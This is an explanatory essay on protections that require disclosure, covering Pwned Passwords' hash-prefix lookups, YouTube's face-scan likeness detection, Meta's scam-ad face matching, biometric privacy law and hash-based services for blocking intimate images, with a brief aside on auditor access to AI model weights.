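# Safety measures that require disclosing what they protect

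## Why some protection requires disclosure

Some safety measures work only if someone first discloses the thing at risk, or something close to it. YouTube needs a scan of a person's real face to find fake videos of it. An auditor who wants to look inside an AI model needs some access to its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Disclosure therefore creates added exposure, meaning the risk that exists only because of the disclosure, beyond any risk from what was already public or in other hands. Whether the protection justifies that risk depends a great deal on how much the recipient needs to see, which is often less than it first asked for.

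### Checking a password without showing it

People reuse passwords, so attackers who obtain them from one website try them on others. Anyone choosing a password therefore has a reason to check whether it has already leaked. The naive way to check is to send the password to whoever keeps the list of leaks, but this creates the problem the person is checking for, because a stranger now has the password.

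Pwned Passwords, a free service of the breach-notification site Have I Been Pwned, at first accepted either the plain password or its full hash. A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file or a piece of text, and any change to the input changes the code completely. Working backwards from the hash to the input is impractical, but anyone can hash a list of likely passwords and look for a match, so the full hash of a common password hides very little. Troy Hunt, the security researcher behind the site, announced in *Enhancing Pwned Passwords Privacy by Exclusively Supporting Anonymity* (2018) that he would end both options on June 1, 2018, partly to avoid responsibility for other people's passwords.

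Junade Ali, an engineer at the network company Cloudflare, designed the replacement. Cloudflare's *Validating Leaked Passwords with k-Anonymity* presents it as a way to search without disclosing a complete hash. Hunt illustrates it with the password "P@ssw0rd" in *Understanding Have I Been Pwned's Use of SHA-1 and k-Anonymity*. The user's side computes the password's hash, which is 40 hexadecimal characters long and begins 21BD1, and sends only those first five characters. The server returns the other 35 characters of every leaked hash that begins with 21BD1, along with the number of times each password has appeared in breaches. The user's side then checks the reply for its own 35 characters, which in Hunt's example appeared with a count of 83,129. The server never receives the password or the result of this check.

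A hexadecimal character has 16 possible values, so five of them sort all hashes into 16⁵ = 1,048,576 groups. The database contains 2,048,908,128 hashes, according to the documentation of *haveibeenfiltered*, a tool that packs the whole database into one file, so each group has about 1,954. Older descriptions give around 800 because they predate the database more than doubling in size. Five characters is a compromise between four, which would make each reply 16 times as long, and six, which would shrink each group to about 122 hashes.

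The 1,954 passwords in this group are far from equally likely, so the group hides a password less well than its size suggests. *Enhancing Pwned Passwords Privacy with Padding* (Hunt, 2020) lists some of the other passwords that share the prefix 21BD1. At the time, "P@ssw0rd" had appeared 52,579 times in breaches, out of 59,087 for the whole group, while "020293" had appeared 3,474 times and "sparky50" 485 times. If people check passwords in roughly the proportions in which they leak, anyone who sees 21BD1 and guesses "P@ssw0rd" will be right about nine times in ten, provided the password is in the database.

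Adding more hashes to the database does not fix this, because the five characters still let an attacker rule out all but about one in a million of the guesses on any list. Li, Pal, Ali and colleagues measured how much the prefix helps an attacker in *Protocols for Checking Compromised Credentials* (2019). Their simulated attacker sees the prefix, knows the username, and tries to log in to that person's account on another site. They drew the test accounts from about 1.3 billion leaked username-password pairs. For people with no earlier leaked password, the prefix raised the attacker's success rate from 0.7% to 32.9% on the first guess, from 1.5% to 49.5% within ten guesses, and from 5.8% to 71.1% within a thousand, though many sites lock an account long before a thousand guesses.

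These figures describe a bad case, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because the attacker has to see the query and also tie it to a username. When a shop's server checks passwords for all its customers, the queries arrive mixed together without names, but when a query comes from someone's own laptop, the network address may identify them. Still, the result undercuts a common argument that a disclosure is harmless. Hunt defended a similar six-character search for email addresses by counting the 16³⁴ possible hashes behind each prefix and concluding that the prefix reveals nothing useful. The count is correct, but it doesn't measure the risk for passwords, because attackers guess from a list of things people actually type.

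Password checks can disclose less, but with tradeoffs. Li and colleagues designed a version that copies common passwords into many groups, so that the group reveals little about which password someone is checking. An attacker who sees the group gains no advantage from it, up to a chosen number of guesses. In the setting they benchmarked, each check used 558 kilobytes of traffic instead of 32. Users can also avoid sending queries by downloading the whole database, which *haveibeenfiltered* compresses into 1.79 gigabytes. However, the downloaded copy becomes outdated, and it wrongly flags about one safe password in 128.

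Private set intersection addresses the general form of the problem. It is a protocol by which two parties learn which items they both hold without showing each other the rest. Pwned Passwords uses a related but weaker scheme, since the user receives hundreds or thousands of leaked hashes unrelated to the query. Li and colleagues found that the full-strength protocols use too much bandwidth for a list of billions. Private set intersection also does not by itself prevent dishonest inputs. *Authenticated Private Set Intersection* (2025) points out that if the possible items are few enough to list, a cheating party can put all of them in its own set and learn everything the other side holds.

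### Matching, admission and inspection

Passwords are an easy case because the list of leaked ones is already public, so its keeper can share it, and because the comparison is exact, so it can be done with hashes. Most protective systems lack at least one of these advantages and require disclosure for one of three reasons: matching requires reference data, admission requires a fact about the person, and inspection requires the object itself.

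Reference data is whatever a system must hold to recognise or check the thing it protects. For a face or a voice, this is usually a biometric template, a string of numbers that software computes from the face or voice. Two photographs of one person give similar but almost never identical templates, so the system has to measure how close they are, which it can't do with cryptographic hashes. Pictures raise the same difficulty, since resizing one produces a different file. The usual solution is a perceptual hash, a short code that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or lightly edits the image. Two codes that differ in only a few places probably come from the same picture. But this also means that the code carries information about what the picture looks like. Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, rebuilt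 recognisable approximations of photographs from the codes alone.

A doorkeeper needs to know one thing about a person but often learns much more. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke et al., 2020) gives the example of a driver's licence, which shows every detail on the card in order to prove that the holder is old enough to enter. Cutting out the date of birth would not help, because nobody would trust the scrap. The paper calls this the bundling problem. A fairly direct cryptographic solution is the anonymous credential, a signed digital token that proves one fact about its holder, such as being over 18, without naming the holder. A trusted body must still establish the fact before signing, so the holder still has to disclose personal details, but only to that body. A related tool, the zero-knowledge proof, proves that a statement is true and reveals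 nothing else. With one, a person could show that the birth date on a signed document is more than 18 years ago while keeping the date private.

It is harder to limit what an inspection discloses, because the inspector often cannot say in advance which part of the object will matter. The least access an outsider can have to an AI model is black-box access, which means only sending it inputs and seeing its outputs. An auditor with black-box access works much as an ordinary user does, but more systematically. White-box access lets an auditor inspect the weights and the internal activations (the intermediate numbers a model produces while processing an input), or run computations on them. It allows much more thorough tests, but in its simplest form it gives the auditor direct access to the weights.

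Special hardware might let an auditor's program examine a model's weights while the auditor receives only the results. The program would run in a secure enclave, a walled-off part of a computer that even the machine's operator should be unable to read. The auditor and the owner of the weights could both check that the agreed program ran by using attestation, a signed statement from the hardware identifying the program running inside. Both would then have to trust the chip's maker. Trask and colleagues describe a general pattern of this sort, which they call recursive oversight: appointing someone to watch over sensitive information creates another well-informed party who could misuse it.

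Trask and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the copy problem. Once a person shares information, the recipient controls its use, and only law or social pressure stands in the way of abuse. They think the barriers to solving this are less fundamental than they look, and expect that as the tools mature, it will become less legitimate for a service to claim it needs a copy of the data. The password case gives them some support, since one design change removed the need to send the password at all. But the new design still disclosed five characters, which seem insignificant but were very useful to an attacker under bad conditions.

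### How disclosed material does harm

Disclosed material can do harm in five ways: thieves may steal it from the holder, insiders may misuse it, the holder may start using it for a different purpose, the law may force the holder to hand it over, and someone may link it with separate records. These harms need different defences, so a design that addresses one may not address the others.

Theft is the most familiar risk. The counter on the front page of Have I Been Pwned shows 1,054 breached websites and 17.9 billion breached addresses. Victims often learn of a theft late, as Hunt (2026) complains in *1,000 Data Breaches Later, the Disclosure Lag is Worse Than Ever*. The surest defence is to hold less data. Pwned Passwords does not record which email address a password appeared beside because, as Hunt explains in *2 Billion Email Addresses Were Exposed, and We Indexed Them All*, a thief who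 took billions of matched pairs could unlock an untold number of accounts at once.

Sending the first five characters of a password's hash protects the password tolerably well if a website checks it only once it is complete, but hardly at all if the website checks it after every keystroke. Have I Been Pwned's *API Documentation* warns against checking after every keystroke because someone who can view the incoming requests at Cloudflare, such as an insider, could then work out the password. The first request contains the hash prefix for a single character, and with only a hundred or so candidates, the prefix almost certainly identifies that character. Knowing the first character, the insider can work out the second from the next request, and so on.

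Purpose change means using disclosed data for something other than the protection it was given for. *Revealing the Landscape of Privacy-Enhancing Technologies in the Context of Data Markets* (2021) notes that recipients can copy data, resell it or put it to a new use without telling the person it came from. Often only a contract prevents this. The email version of the prefix search returns hundreds of other people's partial hashes, each with the names of the breached sites where that person's address appeared. The terms of use require the searcher to discard these hashes and site names after receiving them.

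According to *Revealing the Landscape of Privacy-Enhancing Technologies in the Context of Data Markets*, letting the recipient compute an answer from the data without ever controlling the data, for instance inside a secure enclave, is a stronger barrier than a contract.

Unlike the other harms, legal compulsion can occur even when the company holding the data is honest. A court or government can order the company to hand over what it has, or to use its system for something new. When Apple proposed in 2021 to check users' photographs against a list of known child abuse images, critics objected that governments could press Apple, or the organisation supplying the list, to add other images. Hawkes and colleagues report that Apple abandoned the plan after the backlash. A company's promises are weak protection because it may have no choice but to break them. Not holding the data works better,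 because an operator that receives only five characters cannot hand over any more than that.

Linking records can cause harm even when each one is fairly harmless alone. The prefix 21BD1 doesn't identify anyone by itself, but combining it with a username makes it much easier to break into that person's account, an effect Li and colleagues measured. The exposure added by a single disclosure is therefore hard to judge, because it depends on what other information the holder, or a later thief, can combine with it.

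### Who bears the exposure

Some measures require the owner to disclose the same thing they protect, such as a face, an intimate image or a set of model weights. If such a measure fails, it can cause the harm it was meant to prevent. The same person or company stands to gain and to lose, so the owner can at least weigh the benefit against the risk. There is also a minimum the owner must disclose, because a system cannot recognise a face without something derived from that face. If that data leaks, the person cannot change their face as they could change a password.

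With identity checks for access to AI models, by contrast, the user hands over a passport to protect people whom some other user might harm with the model. A user with no bad intentions bears the added exposure and gets little from it beyond access. The check may still be justified, but users cannot settle that by weighing their own risks and benefits, because the risks and benefits fall on different people. There is more room to limit the disclosure, however. Because the passport is not what the check protects, the company could in principle learn only the fact it needs without seeing the passport.

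## YouTube's face registry for finding deepfakes

YouTube's likeness detection tool searches new videos for the faces of people who have signed up, so they can find AI-generated fakes of themselves and ask YouTube to remove them. Mikhail Varshavski, a physician with more than 14 million subscribers who performs as Doctor Mike, uses it to review dozens of AI-manipulated videos a week, according to CNBC's *YouTube’s new AI deepfake tracking tool is alarming experts and creators* (2025). He first came across a deepfake of himself on TikTok, where it was promoting a "miracle" supplement.

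Amjad Hanif, YouTube's vice president of creator products, pointed out in Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025) that people could ask YouTube to take down fakes of their face or voice before the tool existed. They still can, without signing up. Those who provide a face scan also get a search for fakes. Users post hundreds of hours of footage every minute, too much for anyone to check by hand, so the search is very useful to Varshavski but much less useful to someone whom nobody has tried to fake.

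### From celebrities to every adult

YouTube began developing the tool in 2024 with Creative Artists Agency, a Hollywood talent agency. *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) traces the rollout. The two companies announced their partnership in December 2024 and planned to start with actors and professional athletes. In April 2025 YouTube named its first creator testers, including Varshavski and MrBeast, though accounts differ on whether tests with creators had begun in 2024 or early 2025. In October 2025 YouTube started opening the tool to its Partner Program, whose more than 3 million members can earn money from their videos.

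YouTube then opened the tool to groups that had less and less to do with making videos for a living. In March 2026 it admitted a pilot group of government officials, political candidates and journalists. It would not name them, even when reporters asked about President Trump, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). In April it admitted entertainers and their agents, who did not need a YouTube channel, according to YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026). In May it opened the tool to everyone aged 18 and over, with effectively no strict test of who counts as a creator, Android Authority reported.

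YouTube is also extending the tool from faces to voices. In September 2026, it said it would add speaking voices later that year to make matches more accurate (Stout, 2026, *Made on YouTube 2026*). On December 4, it began rolling out a tool that finds AI imitations of participating artists' singing voices (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). People who enrolled their faces under the June 2026 terms had already consented to YouTube processing the audio in their videos to search for their voice, and YouTube had warned them that it might later ask for a voice sample.

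### How enrolment and matching work

According to YouTube's help page, *Likeness detection on YouTube*, the owner or manager of a channel first agrees to let YouTube use biometric technology to search for their likeness. They then submit a government ID and a short selfie video, which Google may take up to five days to check. If several people appear on a channel, each has to enrol separately.

YouTube computes a template of the person's face from the selfie video and from images of them in their own uploads. The uploads probably help because they show the face from more angles and in more kinds of light than a few seconds of selfie video. When anyone posts a video, the system finds the faces in it and compares them with the templates of enrolled people. It searches each video only once, when it is posted, so it will not find a fake that was already on the site when its victim enrolled.

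Because face templates match only approximately, some matches will be wrong, and a larger registry produces more of these errors. If the system confused two strangers once in a million comparisons, and all 3 million members of the Partner Program enrolled, each face in a new video would produce three false matches on average. YouTube can discard many of them by also checking whether the face looks AI-generated, but this check is imperfect too. YouTube warns on its help page that people may see genuine footage of themselves in their results, such as clips of their videos on other channels. Hanif told CNBC that early testing had gone well but gave no accuracy figures.

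The enrolled person sees a list of matches. For each one, they can request removal on privacy grounds, file a copyright complaint if the video reuses their own footage, or archive the match, which leaves the video up. YouTube's staff review the privacy requests and may refuse them, for instance if the video is parody or satire. YouTube may show these reviewers a still from the selfie video to help them recognise the person.

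Since August 2026 a match can also become a likeness claim, which can block a video entirely. *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) lists four grounds on which the uploader can dispute the claim: the person gave explicit consent, the video is parody, satire or in the public interest, nobody altered it or made it with AI, or the person does not appear in it. YouTube has not said how long disputes take, how many succeed or whether a human reviews every one. The last ground exists largely because face matching makes mistakes, which leave uploaders to dispute claims meant to protect someone else.

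### What YouTube keeps

YouTube stores the selfie video, the person's full legal name and the template together under one identifier. It keeps them for up to three years after the person last signed in to YouTube. Each sign-in restarts the three years, so the limit never takes effect for people who use YouTube regularly and mostly protects those who have abandoned their accounts.

Turning the tool off deletes all three, although YouTube may take up to 24 hours to stop finding matches. YouTube also stops storing them if the person deletes their account. Information from the government ID is stored separately in the person's Google Payments Profile, where they can delete it at any time.

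YouTube could compare faces with only a template. Keeping the video too lets it show reviewers a still, and would let it compute a new template if it changed its software. But the video also makes the registry more attractive to thieves. It shows a moving, well-lit face and is attached to a verified legal name, while a template would take work to turn back into a face. Thieves could try to use the video to pass another company's selfie check.

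Some of the data also reaches people outside YouTube. If several people have enrolled through one channel, the tool shows each person's full legal name beside the matches for their face, and everyone with access to that part of the channel can see it. This matters little to presenters who use their own names, but if someone performs under a pseudonym to keep strangers away from their home, a newly hired editor could learn their legal name and use it to search for their address.

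Now that YouTube has opened enrollment to all adults, the typical person who enrolls reveals more by doing so. MrBeast's name and face were public long before he enrolled, and anyone who wants to imitate him has hours of footage to work from, so a short selfie video adds little. A person who has never posted a video submits the same data, but it gives YouTube a verified link between their face and legal name that it may not have had before. They are also less likely to be impersonated, at least on YouTube, so they probably benefit less from enrolling.

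### Why YouTube asks for an ID

YouTube requires a passport even from people whose faces are already all over the internet. It says the ID check prevents fraud and abuse, and its *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* adds that the check reserves the tool for the people it is meant to protect.

The explanation is a good one, because anyone can collect pictures of a well-known person and claim to be them. An impostor who enrolled successfully would receive a running list of new videos in which that person appears. Some of the footage would be genuine, so a stalker could use the list to follow the person's movements through other people's uploads. The impostor could also ask YouTube to remove videos, or try to block them with likeness claims.

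This justifies checking the ID once, but gives less reason to keep the details. YouTube lets people delete the ID information from their Payments Profile at any time, which suggests that the search can run without it. TikTok began testing a similar tool in 2026. Net Influencer's *TikTok Tests AI Likeness Detection Tool, Following YouTube’s Playbook on Deepfakes* reports that TikTok sends creators to an outside company, Jumio, for the ID check and live selfie. The Verge's *TikTok is testing an AI likeness detection tool* reports that TikTok told the site it does not retain ID documents. This leaves less for a thief to take from TikTok, but one more company handles the ID.

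YouTube could perhaps do without the ID for established creators. It already has a live selfie and the channel's videos, and if the faces match, the person enrolling is very probably the person on the channel. This method would not work for an actor with no channel, or for a channel that never shows its owner. It would also be weaker against an impostor who uses face-swapping software during the selfie. Still, for the millions of creators who show their faces on their own channels, a name adds little proof.

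### The faces of people who never enrolled

The system can find enrolled faces in a video only by scanning the other faces too. YouTube acknowledges that it scans the faces of everyone who appears in a new video, including children. It says it discards the scans immediately, stores nothing about people who have not enrolled, and cannot identify them. On this basis it denies that it performs facial recognition on everyone in its videos.

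The denial is a fair description of how the tool works today, because YouTube has reference data only for people who enrolled. But YouTube controls what the registry contains, and the same software would find anyone whose template YouTube added, with or without that person's agreement. A government that wanted to know where a dissident had appeared on video would only need YouTube to add that person's face. Critics of Apple's abandoned photo-scanning plan had the same worry.

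There is no sign that any government has asked for this. A single scan adds only a tiny amount of exposure for a bystander if YouTube deletes it as promised. But bystanders get nothing in return, can't withdraw because they never enrolled, and have to trust YouTube to delete the scan. Many will never know that YouTube scanned their faces in a stranger's video of a street or a school play.

### The dispute over training AI

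In December 2025 CNBC reported that the tool's terms could allow Google to train AI models on creators' biometric data. The sign-up form linked to Google's general privacy policy, under which Google may use public content, including biometric information, "to help train Google's AI models and build products and features". YouTube replied that Google had never trained AI models on this data. It said it would review the form's wording to avoid confusion but would not change the underlying policy, because it had promised on its help page since launch to use the data only to verify identity and run the tool.

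Two of the critics CNBC quoted, Dan Neely of Vermillio and Luke Arrigoni of Loti, are chief executives of companies that search the internet for unauthorised uses of their clients' likenesses. Both said they would not currently recommend that clients sign up with YouTube, but they have an obvious interest in saying so because their companies compete with its tool. Loti had opened its own product to the general public and raised $16.2 million that year, according to Biometric Update's *Google allows biometrics for YouTube likeness detection to be used in AI* (2025). Both companies also need to know what a client looks like, so a client who follows their advice moves the risk to a smaller company rather than avoiding it.

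They can have this interest and still be right about the wording. If a company's privacy policy allows more than its help page promises, a cautious person will plan around the policy. But the clause may not have covered the selfie videos, since it concerns public content and people submit the selfies privately.

Arrigoni feared, more specifically, that the terms let someone link a name to a face's biometrics and then create a more convincing synthetic version of that person. For a popular creator, enrolling adds little to this risk, which already exists. CNBC had reported earlier that Google trains its video generator, Veo 3, on a subset of YouTube's more than 20 billion videos, which could include several hundred hours of Varshavski. A model would learn far more about his face and voice from those hours than from a selfie. Creators may have good reason to object to that training, but they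 can't prevent it by refusing to enrol.

YouTube's help page now says more clearly that YouTube does not use the setup data to train Google's generative AI models without the person's consent. This promise is slightly weaker than the one YouTube made to politicians and journalists in March 2026, that it does not use the data for generative AI, because it leaves YouTube free to ask for consent. Those who enrol can also choose to tick a box that allows YouTube to make its detection software better with the templates of their face and voice. People can untick it later, which stops further use but does not undo training already done.

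### How much protection the search provides

YouTube has little evidence that the tool helps people, and some of that evidence suggests it doesn't. Hanif told CNBC that removals were low because creators mostly looked at the matches and decided they were fine. Agents and rights advocates told CNBC that removals were low because creators were confused by the tool or did not know about it. In March 2026 Hanif again told reporters that creators had flagged relatively few videos over the past year, and described most of what the tool found as "fairly benign or additive to their overall business".

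YouTube earns money from videos that stay up, and agents earn money by protecting clients from misuse, so both have reasons to prefer their own account. Another explanation is that some matches are genuine footage, which YouTube's privacy rules do not allow people to remove, and these lower the share of matches that lead to a request. YouTube has not published the figures needed to settle the question: how many people have enrolled, how many fakes the tool finds and misses, and how often a request succeeds.

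A low number of removals wouldn't make the tool useless. A single convincing video of Varshavski giving bad medical advice could harm his viewers, and finding it on the first day rather than the thirtieth could matter a great deal. But his case is unusual. Most of the adults who have been able to join since May 2026 would be giving YouTube a face scan to guard against something that may never happen, so for them the benefit and the risk are more evenly balanced (discussed in the section on when added exposure outweighs protection).

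The search also covers only YouTube. Someone who wants the same protection on other platforms, such as TikTok, has to submit another selfie and verify their identity again on each one. Privacy advocates have warned that YouTube's tool could make it normal to give biometric data to large technology companies, according to Malwarebytes' *YouTube wants your face to fight deepfakes* (2026). A single registry for all platforms would avoid repeated disclosures, but it would also be a much more valuable target for thieves.

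### Meta's narrower search

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, matches faces for a more limited purpose. In October 2024 it announced a test of face matching to detect scam adverts that use pictures of celebrities. When Meta's other systems flag an advert as a possible scam and it shows a public figure, the software compares the face with that person's profile pictures. If the faces match and Meta confirms the scam, it blocks the advert. Meta said it deletes the facial data from the advert straight after the comparison, whether or not it finds a match.

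Celebrities don't have to send Meta a selfie or a passport for this. Meta chooses whom to protect, uses pictures they have already posted, and decides what to block. YouTube needs an ID largely because it gives enrolled people a list of matches and power over other people's posts. Meta's scheme gives celebrities neither, so an impostor would gain nothing by enrolling.

Meta enrolled public figures without first getting their consent, then told them and let them opt out, whereas YouTube waits for people to sign up. But when Meta extended the scheme to Britain and the European Union in 2025, it asked public figures there to opt in. The scheme does not protect private individuals whose faces are used in scams.

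YouTube could still adopt the order of Meta's checks. Meta first looks for signs of a scam, then compares faces only in the adverts that look suspicious. If YouTube first looked for signs of AI generation and searched for faces only in videos with those signs, it would avoid scanning most of the bystanders in ordinary footage. But it would miss any fake good enough to pass the first check, and those fakes do the most damage. The size of that loss would depend on how well YouTube can recognise AI-generated video, and the genuine clips in people's results suggest that it still has trouble.

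### What biometric privacy law requires

The best-known American law on face registries is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which covers voiceprints and scans of face geometry. Before a company collects either, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and obtain a written release, which since 2024 can be signed electronically. The company must publish a retention policy and destroy the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. It may not sell the data or otherwise profit from it. It may disclose the data only in a few circumstances, including in response to a valid warrant or subpoena, so the law offers little protection against legal compulsion.

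YouTube's rules closely follow Illinois law. YouTube asks for explicit agreement to biometric processing, and its limit of three years from the last sign-in looks very much like the Illinois deadline. The law's requirement to state a purpose also gives some legal force to YouTube's promise about training, at least for people in Illinois. If YouTube wanted to use their templates for something new, it would probably have to ask for their agreement again.

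The ban on profit could become hard to apply. YouTube has considered letting people earn money from videos that use their likeness, as copyright owners already do through its Content ID system. Flynn (2026) reports in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* that artists cannot yet do this with the singing-voice tool, but Diab told her that control "may lead to future opportunities". If YouTube took a share of the earnings, a court might have to decide whether it was profiting from the templates or only from the videos.

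Companies take the Illinois law seriously because individuals can sue under it without proving any harm beyond the violation itself. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, and in a class action these add up. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over software that suggested whom to tag in photographs. In 2021 it shut that system down and said it would delete more than a billion face templates. When Meta returned to face matching with its test against scam adverts, it left out Illinois and Texas. Texas has a similar law, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

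Courts and regulators disagree about bystanders. In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024), a man who had never used Facebook sued because it had scanned his face in photographs that his friends uploaded. Facebook had computed a string of numbers from his face to compare with its users' templates, but it could not identify him from those numbers, so a federal appeals court held that Illinois's biometric privacy law did not apply. YouTube describes its scans of unenrolled people in almost the same terms.

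European regulators have taken the opposite view of a very similar case. In its 2020 guidelines on video devices, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, discussed a hotel whose cameras recognise VIP guests. The VIPs have agreed to the scheme, but the cameras have to scan every other guest to find them. The Board concluded that the hotel would be breaking the law unless the other guests had consented too. YouTube relies on consent only for people who enrol. For everyone else it relies on its "legitimate interests", a ground that European law accepts for ordinary personal data but not for biometric data used to identify people. YouTube's position in Europe therefore depends on persuading regulators that scanning a face to rule it out does not count as trying to identify the person.

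## Intimate images: from sending the picture to sending a fingerprint

In November 2017 Facebook began a small trial in Australia for people who feared that someone, often a former partner, would post intimate pictures of them. To have a picture blocked, they had to send it to Facebook, where an employee would look at it. The services that replaced the trial require only a perceptual hash, which the person's phone or computer calculates from the picture. This is a great improvement, but the hash still reveals more than some of the organisations involved have told the public.

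### Facebook's trial

Facebook already removed intimate pictures when people reported them, and blocked further copies. The trial extended this to pictures that nobody had posted yet. Antigone Davis, Facebook's global head of safety, described the steps in *The Facts*. A person filled in a form on the website of the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, and sent the picture to themselves on Messenger. The Commissioner's office told Facebook about the form but never saw the picture. A trained Facebook employee viewed the picture and computed its hash, which Facebook kept to block later uploads. Facebook then asked the person by email to delete the picture from the Messenger thread, and deleted its own copy once they had. If they missed the email, the picture presumably stayed on Facebook's servers.

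In *Facebook Fingerprinting Photos to Prevent Revenge Porn* (2017), the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that people had to send Facebook copies of all their intimate photos, and that Facebook would then block only those photos, and only on Facebook. He was right about the narrow coverage, but Facebook was where many victims' friends, relatives and colleagues would see a picture. Cindy Southworth, who founded a project on technology and domestic violence and advised Facebook on the trial, argued that people who had never tried to leave an abusive partner could not understand victims' terror of exposure. Someone facing that threat might reasonably choose to let one trained stranger see the picture rather than risk people they know seeing it.

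Many people asked why Facebook couldn't compute the hash on the user's own device, so that no stranger had to see the picture. The Register's *The NAKED truth* reproduced two reasons that Alex Stamos, Facebook's chief security officer, gave on Twitter. The first was that companies usually keep fingerprinting algorithms out of the software they give to users, so that people can't study the algorithms and find ways around them. The second was that Facebook needed humans to review the pictures to prevent "adversarial reporting", in which someone submits an ordinary picture, such as a news photograph, to get it censored.

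Pursuit (2017), the University of Melbourne's magazine, rejected both reasons. It cited Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everyone knows how it works, and argued that people could learn to evade a secret algorithm by trial and error. Facebook could check for false reports when a picture triggered a match, because it would have access to the picture then. Several readers of Schneier's blog had already suggested this on the day of the post. Under their scheme, Facebook's staff would see a victim's picture only if someone tried to post it.

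### Moving the calculation to the user's device

Facebook adopted much the same design within a few years. In 2019 it published PDQ, its image-hashing algorithm, which greatly weakened the case for calculating hashes on its own servers. In 2021, according to Meta's *NCII pilot history*, the company merged the trial into StopNCII, a free service for adults run by the British charity SWGfL. (NCII stands for non-consensual intimate images.) The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit, runs a similar service called Take It Down for pictures of people under 18.

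The new design made it possible to help children. Facebook had limited its trial to adults, and a nude picture of a child can be illegal even when the child sends it. NCMEC, which runs *Take It Down*, tells young people not to send their pictures to anyone. Their device computes each picture's hash, and NCMEC adds it to a list for participating platforms.

StopNCII works in the same way and collects very little else. According to its *FAQ*, it does not ask for a name or phone number, and users can track their case with a case number and a PIN. It keeps network addresses in its logs for up to 30 days but does not link them to cases. Because users are anonymous, someone who loses the PIN can never withdraw their hashes. Even withdrawing a hash may not fully undo the disclosure, because the participating companies reserve the right to keep acting on hashes they have already received.

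By November 2025 people had used StopNCII to protect 2 million images in more than 785,000 cases, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). The number of images had nearly doubled in a year. Take It Down received more than 130,000 submissions covering over 273,000 images and videos in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, up from about 48,000 submissions and 89,000 hashes in 2023. These figures show strong demand, but they don't measure how many uploads the platforms blocked.

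Coverage is also much wider than in 2017. Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses* lists Google, Meta, Reddit, Snap, X, Pornhub and OnlyFans among StopNCII's partners. The services still can't stop someone from posting a picture on a site that hasn't joined or sending it through an encrypted messaging app.

Victims also need a copy of the picture, which they may not have if a partner took it. According to SWGfL, Meta said in late 2025 that it would soon start using StopNCII to give other companies hashes of the intimate images it had removed from its own apps. A victim without a copy could then report the picture on Instagram and have other sites block it. But this helps only after someone has posted the picture.

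### How platforms compare hashes

PDQ turns each picture into a hash of 256 bits, or ones and zeros. To compare two pictures, a platform counts the positions at which their hashes differ, a number called the Hamming distance. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) cites measurements showing that ordinary edits such as resizing often change fewer than 10% of the bits, while most pairs of different pictures differ in more than 30%. For a 256-bit hash, these proportions are about 26 and 77 bits.

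Suppose a platform treats two pictures as a match if their hashes differ in at most 31 places. If someone posts a smaller copy of a reported picture and its hash differs in 12 places, the platform catches it. The platform ignores an unrelated holiday photograph whose hash differs in 120 places. But if someone crops the reported picture heavily, the hash might change in 90 places, and the platform misses it. Raising the limit to 90 would catch this copy but also flag many unrelated pictures.

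StopNCII fingerprints videos with MD5, a cryptographic hash, so trimming even one second from a video produces a completely different hash. But a thief could learn practically nothing about what the video shows from an MD5 hash, and could learn more from a perceptual hash.

### False reports and false matches

StopNCII and Take It Down accept hashes without seeing the pictures behind them, so people can submit the hash of any picture. By contrast, analysts review each file at least three times before adding its hash to NCMEC's main list of child sexual abuse material. With StopNCII, platforms review a picture only after someone uploads a match, and then decide whether it breaks their rules. If a prankster submits the hash of a politician's portrait, a reviewer at each platform can catch it the first time someone posts the portrait there.

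Under Facebook's original design, the company had already seen the picture, so it could block an upload immediately. A platform that checks later has seen only a hash, and must decide what to do with a matching upload while it waits for a reviewer. If it leaves the picture up, the victim's friends may see it, but if it holds the picture back, false reports can delay legitimate posts. Holding matches back seems clearly better for intimate images, since delaying a news photograph does much less harm than exposing an intimate image for an hour.

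Some false reports will also be harder for reviewers to recognise than others. Facebook prohibits intimate pictures even when everyone in them has consented, so a reviewer can usually decide by looking. If a malicious person submitted the hash of a performer's own work on OnlyFans, which allows such pictures, the reviewer would see the kind of picture StopNCII exists to block. The site would have to find out whether the performer consented, and StopNCII could not help because it does not know who submitted the hash.

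Unrelated pictures can also match by accident. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, tested PhotoDNA, a Microsoft algorithm that StopNCII also uses. They found different, unaltered pictures with nearly the same hash after hashing between about 25,000 and 131,000 images, depending on how close a match they required. A set of 131,000 images contains about 8.6 billion pairs, so any one pair is very unlikely to match by accident. But a platform compares every upload with its whole list, and at one accidental match per 8.6 billion comparisons, a list of 2 million hashes would wrongly match about one upload in 4,300.

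This estimate is probably too high for ordinary uploads, because the researchers found that portraits of faces are especially likely to match by accident. But in 2017 The Register put Facebook uploads at 250,000 or more pictures a minute, or 360 million a day. At that volume, even one false match per million uploads would mean 360 a day. Platforms therefore need human review even if nobody submits a false report, and the reviewers will sometimes see pictures of people unconnected to the case.

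### What a stolen hash reveals

Pursuit supported hashing on the device, but wanted public evidence that nobody could turn a hash back into a picture. Microsoft had said this was impossible with PhotoDNA. In 2021 the researcher Anish Athalye showed in *Inverting PhotoDNA* that a machine-learning model could use PhotoDNA hashes to produce thumbnail-quality versions of the original pictures, including faces and rough body shapes. The best examples were hand-picked, and results on randomly chosen pictures were less reliable.

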